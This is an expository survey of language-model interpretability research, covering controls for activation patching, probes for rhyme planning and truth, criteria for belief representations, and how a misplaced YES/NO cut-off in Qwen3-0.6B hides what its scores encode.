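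Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, built two kinds of pair from the same multiple-choice questions. One question states that an object is white, asks for its color, and offers (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown. For the first kind, they swapped the right option's letter with another option's, for example labelling white as C and black as A without moving either word. For the second, they left the letters in place and swapped the words. Either change moves the right answer from A to C.

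They had already trained a probe to predict whether each option was correct, using the activation at the line break after it. They patched the probe's direction, and separately the whole activation, from the clean run into the corrupted one. They also had to choose where to patch, because the activation that followed "(A) white" could go after the option that now said "white" or after the one now labelled A. Their restoration score used only the logit of the clean answer.

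| Model and change | Matched by word: direction | Matched by word: whole activation | Matched by letter: direction | Matched by letter: whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, letters swapped | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, words swapped | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B, letters swapped | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, words swapped | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

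Patching the direction worked only when the researchers matched options by letter. Wong and colleagues infer that the feature is tied to the letter, but a simpler explanation, given the design, is that the direction records whether an option is right. White is the right option in both prompts, so the direction's value after "white" would barely differ between the runs, and patching it would change little. Matching by letter would instead mark the option now labelled A as right, which would explain why the model shifts toward A. On this reading, the results are good evidence that the model uses the direction, but weaker evidence that the direction is related to letters.

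The score of 0.18 shows that replacing more of the activation can be less effective. That patch inserted everything the model had computed after "white" at a point where the prompt contained different text. Wong and colleagues suggest that the mismatch interfered with the answer, whereas patching only the single direction left the surrounding information intact.

A second probe, trained to identify the winning option, could decode that option's position in the list soon after the model had processed the last option, but the corresponding letter became decodable only near the answer. Patching the directions this probe used had a negligible effect just after the list. At the opening bracket before the answer, the same patch fully restored the clean answer's logit and sometimes raised it above its clean value. The winner was therefore decodable well before this part of the activation controlled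 the answer.

### Rhymes planned in advance

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and patching to find where models hold a rhyme they have not yet written. They gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", followed by a line break. Each model then wrote the second line, which might end in "night".

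Linear probes were trained to predict the second line's rhyming word from activations at different tokens. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break was clearly more accurate than one at the first word of the new line. For Gemma 3, the largest accuracy gap at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did only about as well as guessing from word frequencies. The models' activations at the line break therefore contained information relevant to the rhyme, but the probes could not show that the models used it.

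To test this, Ma and Rui ran the model on a matching line that ended in "fear", copied its activation at one layer and token into the "fright" run, and measured how often the second line rhymed with "fear". When they patched the rhyme word itself, the rate peaked at 0.96 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.90 in Qwen3-32B on this pair of prompts. They also tried replacing the activation with zeros, and with the activation at the same position in an unrelated sentence about the weather. With both replacements, the rate stayed near zero in every layer, and the 95% confidence intervals reached no higher than 0.17, so disturbing the activation was not enough to produce the new rhyme.

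These peaks provide little evidence about planning, however. In early layers, the activation at "fright" still mostly represents the word itself, so replacing it is close to editing the prompt. The line break is a better test because that token is the same in both prompts. On average over five pairs of prompts, patching it changed the rhyme substantially only in Gemma-3-27B, where the rate peaked at 0.63 in layer 33 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect at any layer, although probes had detected rhyme information there.

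In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. They used path patching to change only these heads' outputs to match the new rhyme word. The model then produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Steering showed the same shift but needed far more data.

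Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma normally uses rhyme information at the line break or only responds to it when it is inserted there. The declining effect of changing the rhyme word's activation favours the first possibility. If changing that activation after layer 30 no longer affects the rhyme, the model must be getting the information from somewhere else.

### Separating content from disturbance

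A random change of the same size as the patch is a better control than setting activations to zero, which alters their size as well as their content. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used this control on models that could either answer a question or give up points to consult an expert. The researchers copied activations between versions of the same question that stated different point deductions or used different wording, and subtracted the effect of the random change. They also replaced activations with themselves, which should change nothing, so any effect would point to an error in the code. Finally, they patched in both directions and required both to shift the choice as predicted, and only 18 of 36 comparisons passed.

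A patch can also fail because of the model's architecture. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, for example, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse attention keys and values from earlier layers. Later computation therefore uses the activations from these late layers only at the last token, so patching them at earlier tokens cannot affect the answer, whatever information they contain.

Other controls test whether the effect comes from the expected part of the donor. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes two for patches to attention heads. The first uses a donor prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, so any effect that remains cannot depend on the particular tokens. The second patches the same number of heads, chosen at random from outside the proposed mechanism.

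### What the donor brings with it

Even a patch that passes all these controls may work by importing an answer the recipient run never computed. This matters especially when testing for unreported beliefs. Suppose a model answers "No" to the smoking question, and patching in an activation from a run where the answer is stated outright changes this to "Yes". This shows that later layers can act on a "Yes" when they receive one, but not that the original run contained one.

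*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) used a control to rule out patches that favour the same answer regardless of the prompt. A patch counted as successful only if it raised the log-probability margin of the right answer by more than 1 when the constraint applied, and changed it by no more than 1 when the researchers had removed the constraint from the recipient prompt. The donor activations came from prompts that stated the constraint explicitly, so a successful patch does not show that the model had already inferred the constraint from the recipient prompt.

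A carefully chosen donor prompt can show whether a patch carries a finished answer or information used to compute one. Suppose the recipient prompt sets a = 2 and asks for a + 5, while the donor sets a = 4 and asks for a + 1. The unpatched answers are 7 and 5. If the patch carries the donor's answer, the model will print 5. If it carries only the value of a, the model will add 5 to 4 and print 9. If both prompts asked for a + 5, the model would print 9 in either case.

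*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) used a design like this, with three possible answers. Among 1,994 informative cases in its main models, the patched run gave the recombined answer 1,969 times and copied the donor's output only 12 times. With a standard donor, the same patch appeared to follow the donor in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run, but copying and recombination would have produced the same answer in every one of them.

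*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) narrowed down the information a patch transfers in another way, by using donors that each differed from the recipient in only one of three input variables. Patching one route through the model changed the answer when the donor differed in variable D, but not when it differed in either of the other two.

Researchers can test what the run that answered "No" contained by copying its activation into a run on a neutral prompt. If this pushes the output toward "Yes", the activation contained something that later layers can use to produce a "Yes". Researchers can then erase the direction that a probe reads from the original run to test whether that information had any effect in that run.

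### Components that compensate

Patching can also understate a component's importance. When researchers disrupt one attention head, other heads that normally contribute little may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that normally adds 10 to the logit margin would appear to add only 3.

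Backup heads are hard to find because removing one while the main heads still work changes little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified eight backup heads. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone distinguished the backups from other heads with an AUC of only 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after three main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94. When a patch has no effect, researchers should therefore also try patching several candidates together.

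Some attention heads make the right answer less likely. A patch that leaves them out can fully restore the behaviour, or even overshoot, while including only part of the mechanism that supports it.

### Dormant routes

When researchers patch only part of an activation, the result is a mixture that neither run produced. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common intervention methods and found that all three produced activations outside the model's natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can be misleading if the unusual activation triggers a computation that the model would not normally perform.

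*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how patching along a direction can give a misleading result. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first value never affects the output, and the second is always zero. Suppose the recipient input is 1 and the donor input is 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as in the donor run. The patch changed the output only through the second value, which is zero in every normal run, even though the matching output suggests that the network stores x along this direction.

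Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model had to finish sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John handing something over, so the right next word is "Mary". Patching along a direction trained with DAS in one MLP layer reduced the margin for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that could affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

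Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the term "illusion" and called such results facts about how networks represent information. They applied the same test to the third value in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the true carrier of x, and found that it also lost 80% of its effect. They also noted that the GPT-2 direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regarded as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in the margin matters even when it rarely changes the answer, because several components may jointly produce that answer.

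Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this more generally by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the tiny network, patching the third value alone raises the output by 4, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also raises it by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. These effects add up to an increase of 4, the same as patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if it leaves out a component with the opposite effect.

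Training that rewards large effects tends to find such parts. The most effective single direction in the tiny network raises the output by about 8.3, twice as much as the full patch. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction trained with DAS moved the margin three times as far as replacing the whole state, both in the last state before the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the full patch, instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. Researchers who report the effect of a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole state at the same place.

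It is less clear how often dormant routes mislead researchers in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted routes in four language models so that they would know which interventions depended on them. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt. Checking how close an activation was to natural ones did not help identify the interventions that succeeded through a planted route. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two such measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance. A better test restricted later neurons to the values they take in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the margin disappeared. Its AUCs were 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons behaved abnormally, but it was unreliable when only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal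 activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of DAS's successes on a grammar task relied on such activity when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

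## Attention heads tested against four criteria for belief

Probes show what a model's activations contain, and interventions such as patching and steering show which activations can affect its output. The first attempts to read a language model's beliefs relied mainly on probes, including contrast-consistent search (Burns and colleagues, 2022) and a classifier of true and false statements (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both and found that they failed on sentences containing "not". They then proposed four criteria that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied those criteria to the residual stream and to single attention heads in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*.

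### A classifier that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. About half were true ("Tripoli is a city in Libya") and half false ("The hyena has a freshwater habitat"). They ran the statements through Facebook's OPT-6.7B and trained a small neural network to predict from the model's activations whether each statement was true. To check that the network had not just learned facts about one topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

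Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this on LLaMA-30B, reading layers 52, 56 and 60 of the model's 60. With an extra set of statements about capitals, accuracy on the held-out topic ranged from 69% to 97%. They then tested the probes on negated statements from two of the topics, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
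| Facts | Other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | Other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | All topics, plus negated company statements | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Other topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | Other topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies | All topics, plus negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so 37% suggests a systematic error. A probe that ignored "doesn't" completely would get most negated facts backwards and score about 18%. The real probes scored between 18% and 50%. After training on the affirmative version of every test fact and 550 negated company statements, they still scored 60% or below on negated facts.

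Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple model of activations that can explain such reversals:

a = μ + τ t<sub>G</sub> + τ p t<sub>P</sub>.

Here μ is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub>. Among negated statements, they differ along t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub>. If a probe learns the direction t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub> from affirmative statements, how well it separates negated ones depends on

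(t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub>) · (t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub>) = |t<sub>G</sub>|² − |t<sub>P</sub>|².

When t<sub>P</sub> is the longer vector, this is negative and the probe calls true negations false.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t<sub>P</sub> explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t<sub>G</sub> about 10%. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUC near 0 on negated sentences in layers 4 to 10, so they scored the false sentence higher in almost every true-false pair. By layer 12 the two directions explained equal shares, and in the middle layers t<sub>G</sub> explained more and the probes transferred well. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of their model, so an early-layer effect probably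 does not fully explain their result. Their probes were also small neural networks, which may have fitted peculiarities of the training topics that a linear probe would have missed.

Including negations in the training data helps a lot. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t<sub>G</sub> on Qwen3-32B using statements about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. Across the study's 15 models, this direction separated held-out true and false statements with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00, but at a cut-off that allowed 1% false positives, the median true-positive rate was 50%.

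### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels learns what people consider true, which is a drawback if the aim is to find what the model considers true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses a rule of logic instead of labels. If a model represents "The earth is flat" as false, it should represent "The earth is not flat" as true, so the probabilities that a probe assigns to the two should sum to one.

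For each statement x<sup>+</sup> and its negation x<sup>−</sup>, the researcher extracts the activations at the last token. To hide which sentence contains "not", the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the affirmative sentences from each affirmative one, does the same for the negated ones, and rescales both groups. The researcher then trains a probe p to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

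(p(x<sup>+</sup>) + p(x<sup>−</sup>) − 1)² + min{p(x<sup>+</sup>), p(x<sup>−</sup>)}².

The squared sum enforces consistency, but a probe that returned 0.5 for everything would satisfy it, so the other term lowers the loss for more confident outputs. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 a loss of 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 a loss of 0.0001. This pushes the probe towards extreme values however unsure the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a CCS probability of 0.99 doesn't measure the model's degree of confidence.

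Burns and colleagues reported that CCS was often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers, but only 62.1% accurate on GPT-J, the only decoder-only model in the study. Levinstein and Herrmann found accuracies of 50% to 57% when they applied CCS to facts and company statements in LLaMA-30B. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the loss does not specify which end of the scale means "true" and the researcher can flip a probe that scores lower.

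The probes had nevertheless achieved a very low loss. At layer 56, their average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, whether or not the sentences were true. They had learned to detect "not", despite the step meant to hide it. A perfect detector of negation satisfies both parts of the loss as well as a perfect detector of truth does.

CCS can also give different answers from one training run to the next. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained it from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. On statements about cities, it reached 99% accuracy in almost every run. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

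Schouten and Bloem trained probes with each term of the CCS loss alone. The consistency term, which expresses the logical idea behind the method, reached only 70% on cities, while the confidence term reached 98%. They explain that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions in which activations vary a lot, and in well-constructed pairs the largest variation is often the contrast between asserting and denying. They replaced the training with an eigenvalue problem that finds directions where the two activations in a pair nearly cancel relative to their size. This has an exact solution, so it needs no random starting point, and it performed about as well as CCS. But it still finds whatever feature the pairs contrast most consistently, which may not be truth.

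### Features that coincide with truth

Better training data can remove the confusion with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that other confusions would remain because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled. This excludes statements such as "We are morally responsible for our choices." Nearly all the true statements that researchers can label are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would score well.

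Training a probe without labels does not solve this problem. A probe could output the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, and, for its negation, the probability that the original statement is false or not commonly believed. Exactly one of these conditions must hold, so the two probabilities sum to one and satisfy CCS's consistency requirement. Requiring the probe to obey all the axioms of probability would exclude some such properties but leave many others. The difference between truth and common belief matters most when a model contains accurate information that contradicts popular opinion, because a probe for common belief would miss that information.

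Even a probe that tracks truth might not read the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. By reversing the uncle's tips, the investor can make excellent forecasts that depend entirely on the uncle's advice. But those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own predictions. Finding out what he believes requires looking at which forecasts guide his purchases.

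### Four criteria

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed requirements based on these failures. Each requirement can be met to varying degrees and applies to a candidate representation and its decoding method together.

- Accuracy: the decoded values should be mostly right on facts the model can be expected to know, such as whether Paris is in France.
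- Coherence: "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should receive the same value, and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" the opposite one. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still sum to one.
- Uniformity: a probe trained on statements about cities should also work, unchanged, on statements about plants.
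- Use: the model should rely on the representation when deciding what to write. Suppose a user who wants to save money asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If researchers push the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the $75 one because it is cheaper.

The record player example is a demanding test because the model's goal stays the same and only its information changes. Many experiments are less demanding. In one that Herrmann and Levinstein cite, Marks and Tegmark altered a model's activations while it judged whether statements were true, and checked whether its judgements got worse. A direction that only made the model more likely to print "False" could pass that test, but it would not make the model recommend the wrong record player.

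They also acknowledge that the use criterion is hard to test in general, because a model's output depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. For example, a model trying to inform and a model trying to deceive both benefit from true beliefs, but they write different things.

### Results for heads and the residual stream

Researchers had already looked for beliefs in single heads, though mostly the beliefs of people in stories. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) probed every head of the video-input model LLaVA-Next-Video for what a character believed, then steered the heads where probing worked best, much as Li and colleagues had done for truthfulness. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that many heads mainly encoded what an all-knowing observer of the story would believe, while a smaller group also encoded the character's belief. A head that separates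 true from false may therefore encode what is true in a story rather than what the model takes to be true of the world.

Mendozza and Søgaard used linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and individual attention heads. Large models met the accuracy criterion well, but coherence was only moderate in all the models. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as evidence of use. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across domains, which meets their uniformity criterion. They describe the results for single heads as particularly encouraging.

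Evidence on use matters most here, because accurate probes often don't show whether a model uses the information they decode. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) used probes to decode both a model's probabilities and the choice that would follow from them. Models whose choices were easier to decode behaved more like an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but how easily the probabilities could be decoded showed no such relationship. The researchers concluded that their probes could not show whether the decoded belief played any causal role. Steering provides stronger evidence of a causal role, but a change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a change of the kind in the record player example.

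Uniformity is easier to achieve by training a probe on many domains than by applying a direction from one domain to another. Poulis and colleagues tested the harder case, transfer to new domains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes could read the truth of simple facts from early or middle layers, but they needed later layers for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Truth directions were reliable mainly for recalled facts and failed when the model had to compute and store intermediate results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared different kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional ("Peter Pan can fly"), and Poulis and colleagues cite it as evidence that the kind of truth limits how far a probe generalises. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a representation that moves between layers,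 provided researchers had a theory of where to look for each statement.

#### Why moderate coherence matters

Coherence is the criterion that the early probes failed most visibly, and recent tests still give mixed results. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to 16 models using pairs of harmful and safe statements about social groups. They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and measured contradiction as

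CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No).

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.85 after the safe statement and 0.88 after the harmful one, and gives "No" 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. If it gives "Yes" 0.92 and 0.14, and "No" 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.20. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the index differed by an average of only 0.07 between pairs made by negation and sets that included rephrased pairs, but by 0.32 when the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so the probes responded to the meaning of "not" to some extent. However, only 28% of layers in these models separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, and harmfulness is not the same as falsehood.

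A belief should respond to evidence, so a reading can change with context and still be coherent. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed related sentences before the statement they were probing and found layers where the reading depended on those sentences. Their interventions indicated that the probed directions help the model draw inferences from the context. In the smoking example, a coherent representation should change when the prompt stipulates that smoking prevents cancer, but not when the prompt is only reworded.

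### Competing answers in one model

Most of these experiments test whether a model represents a single statement as true. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues measured competition between two answers. They asked a model questions such as "What is the capital of France?", sometimes adding a false claim that it was New York, and let the model reason before answering. The model answered all the factual questions correctly when the false claim was absent.

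The researchers tested which answer an activation favours by copying it into a separate run of the same model, in place of "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They let the model continue and checked whether the text mentioned Paris or New York. They repeated this over many layers and token positions and gave each answer a dominance score, the share of activations from which it could be decoded. The table shows the median score for the true answer minus the score for the false one.

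| Added to the question | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False claim, attributed to a Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False claim, attributed to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| False claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

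Asserting the false answer had a much larger effect than mentioning it, so the score doesn't depend only on which words are in the prompt. To test for an effect on the final answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an activation from which only the losing answer could be decoded and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned. Across factual questions and a task about what a pronoun refers to, this moved the logit margin in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A shift in the margin counted as a success even if the answer stayed the same.

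Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the decoded concepts beliefs because the concepts guide behaviour. But the instruction to defer to the user lowered the score most, and a person who agrees to treat a false claim as authoritative need not believe it. The score may reflect the answer the model is about to give. It also correlates with the model's certainty, measured by its output logits. The researchers leave comparing the score with the model's written reasoning to future work, so it is unclear how much the score reveals that the text does not.

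### Are these states beliefs?

Mendozza and Søgaard argue that their results fit minimal functionalism, and that language models can have beliefs on such accounts. Functionalists count a state as a belief because of what it does, such as tracking facts and guiding behaviour, regardless of what it is made of.

Levinstein and Herrmann quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which, so its mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many matters because doing so is useful. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. This reply shows that models could have beliefs, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

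A more specific objection is that the truth direction may not represent what the model itself accepts. In their experiments with historical characters, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of the period believed from falsehoods they did not. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The model thus represents what a character would endorse separately from what is true, and reading either one does not settle what the model itself accepts.

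Others define belief by behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) attributes a belief to a model if the model consistently gives the corresponding answer when asked. If consistent answers are also necessary for belief, a model cannot believe something it always denies, so unreported beliefs are impossible by definition. A broader behavioural test avoids this problem by looking at choices as well as statements. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options and say which attribute had mattered most. The choices were systematic enough to predict, but the models' explanations only partly identified what drove those choices. Herrmann and Levinstein had turned to activations partly because they considered models' behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder weakened that argument by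 successfully predicting capable models' responses from a single inferred number.

How much moderate coherence matters depends on the theory of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree, and note that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. For the philosopher Donald Davidson, a largely coherent system is a precondition for having any beliefs at all. On either view, if a probe returns "true" for a statement that the model denies, but its output changes when someone rephrases the statement, there is little reason to trust the probe over the model's answer. Anyone who claims that a model is withholding a belief therefore needs to test the probe's coherence on that belief, even if the probe does well on average.

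## A small model that answers yes to every logic question

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme case of wrong answers caused by a misplaced cut-off between YES and NO. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, which half of them did. The model answered YES every time and so scored 50%, while a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The model's logit margin for YES over NO had an AUC of 0.887, so most of what the probe found was already in the output scores. Without that comparison, the accuracy and the probe result would suggest that the model represented the correct answer internally but did not report it.

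### One edit from valid to invalid

The arguments come from the dataset in *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 wrote 30 abstract proofs of 8 to 16 steps and then rewrote each one for 20 topics, such as weather and finance. In one weather version, moisture is converging over a city, converging moisture produces thunderclouds, and thunderclouds bring heavy rain. Temperatures also drop wherever a cold front passes, and one is passing the airport. The valid conclusion is that heavy rain occurs and that temperatures drop at the airport.

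Villuri and colleagues paired each valid conclusion with an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning. In the weather example, the invalid conclusion might be that temperatures do not drop at the airport, or that they drop everywhere. Other edits swap the roles of words, such as changing "the bank lends to the firm" to "the firm lends to the bank". There are 30 structures and 20 topics, with two conclusions for each combination, for a total of 1,200 trials.

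All 20 versions of a proof share the same logical structure, so Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe read the answer token, whose identity carries no information because it is always YES. In larger models, whose answers vary, it read the last token of the prompt.

The probe's AUC was at most 0.60 in the first few layers and levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16, which suggests that the model computes something about validity in the layers between. A score based on how many words the conclusion shares with the premises reached 0.76, and a classifier using a separate text encoder reached 0.64. The probe was best at detecting negations (0.994) and worst when an edit replaced one entity with another (0.76 to 0.81). On 73 invalid conclusions with essentially the same words as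 the valid ones, it reached 0.897.

### A good ranking with a bad cut-off

Suppose a model assigns margins of 5, 4.5 and 4 to three valid conclusions and 3.5, 3 and 2.5 to three invalid ones. Its cut-off is 0, so it answers YES to all six and scores 50%. But every valid conclusion has a higher margin than every invalid one, so the AUC is 1, and a cut-off of 3.75 would classify all six correctly.

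The average margin in this example is 3.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.85, so the average is 4.4 standard deviations above the model's cut-off. For Qwen3-0.6B, it was 4.6 standard deviations above. Its margin was positive on all 1,200 trials, although the valid conclusion had the higher margin in about 89% of valid–invalid pairs.

If the model sampled its answers according to their probabilities, even the printed text would contain some of this information. Considering only YES and NO, the model would answer NO 0.7% of the time at a margin of 5 and 7.6% of the time at a margin of 2.5. In 128 samples, that is about one NO at the larger margin and ten at the smaller. The text doesn't show this difference when the model always prints the more likely answer, which is YES in both cases.

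Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two aspects of performance. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models that must decide when to act. If H is the share of valid conclusions that receive a YES (the hit rate) and F is the share of invalid ones that do (the false-alarm rate), then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)),

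where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the two groups are, and the criterion, c, locates the cut-off relative to their midpoint. A model with H = 84% and F = 16% has d′ = 2 and c = 0. If it becomes readier to say YES, so that H = 98% and F = 50%, d′ is still about 2, but c falls to −1 and accuracy falls from 84% to 74%. For a model that always answers YES, both rates are 100% and both z values are infinite, so d′ is undefined. The printed answers then cannot show whether the model can tell the groups apart.

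Sensitivity and criterion are only approximately separable in practice. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by changing prompts in ways meant to shift models towards one answer. In the 14 comparisons where answers were not saturated, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and sensitivity (d′) in three. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together.

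Villuri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing five models with three phrasings, four sets of answer labels and two orders for the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however good the ranking was. Changing the wording could switch the same model from answering all YES to all NO. Margin AUC varied much less across prompts than accuracy did, which is hard to explain if the prompts were changing what the models could work out.

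### Repairing the answers with one number

If the cut-off is the problem, moving it should correct the answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cut-off for the margin on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. The fitted cut-off was 2.93 and hardly changed when a different structure was used for testing. Platt scaling, which fits a slope as well as an offset, did no better.

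This is about as much as any cut-off could achieve. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 would allow at most about 80% accuracy. The probe reached 89.8%, so only the nine points it gained over the cut-off could require access to activations.

An evaluator who knows that half the conclusions are valid can make the repair without labelled examples. Placing the cut-off at the median margin also gave 81.0% accuracy. In ordinary use, however, nobody knows what share of a model's conclusions is valid. A cut-off fitted to one phrasing transfers only partly to others. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

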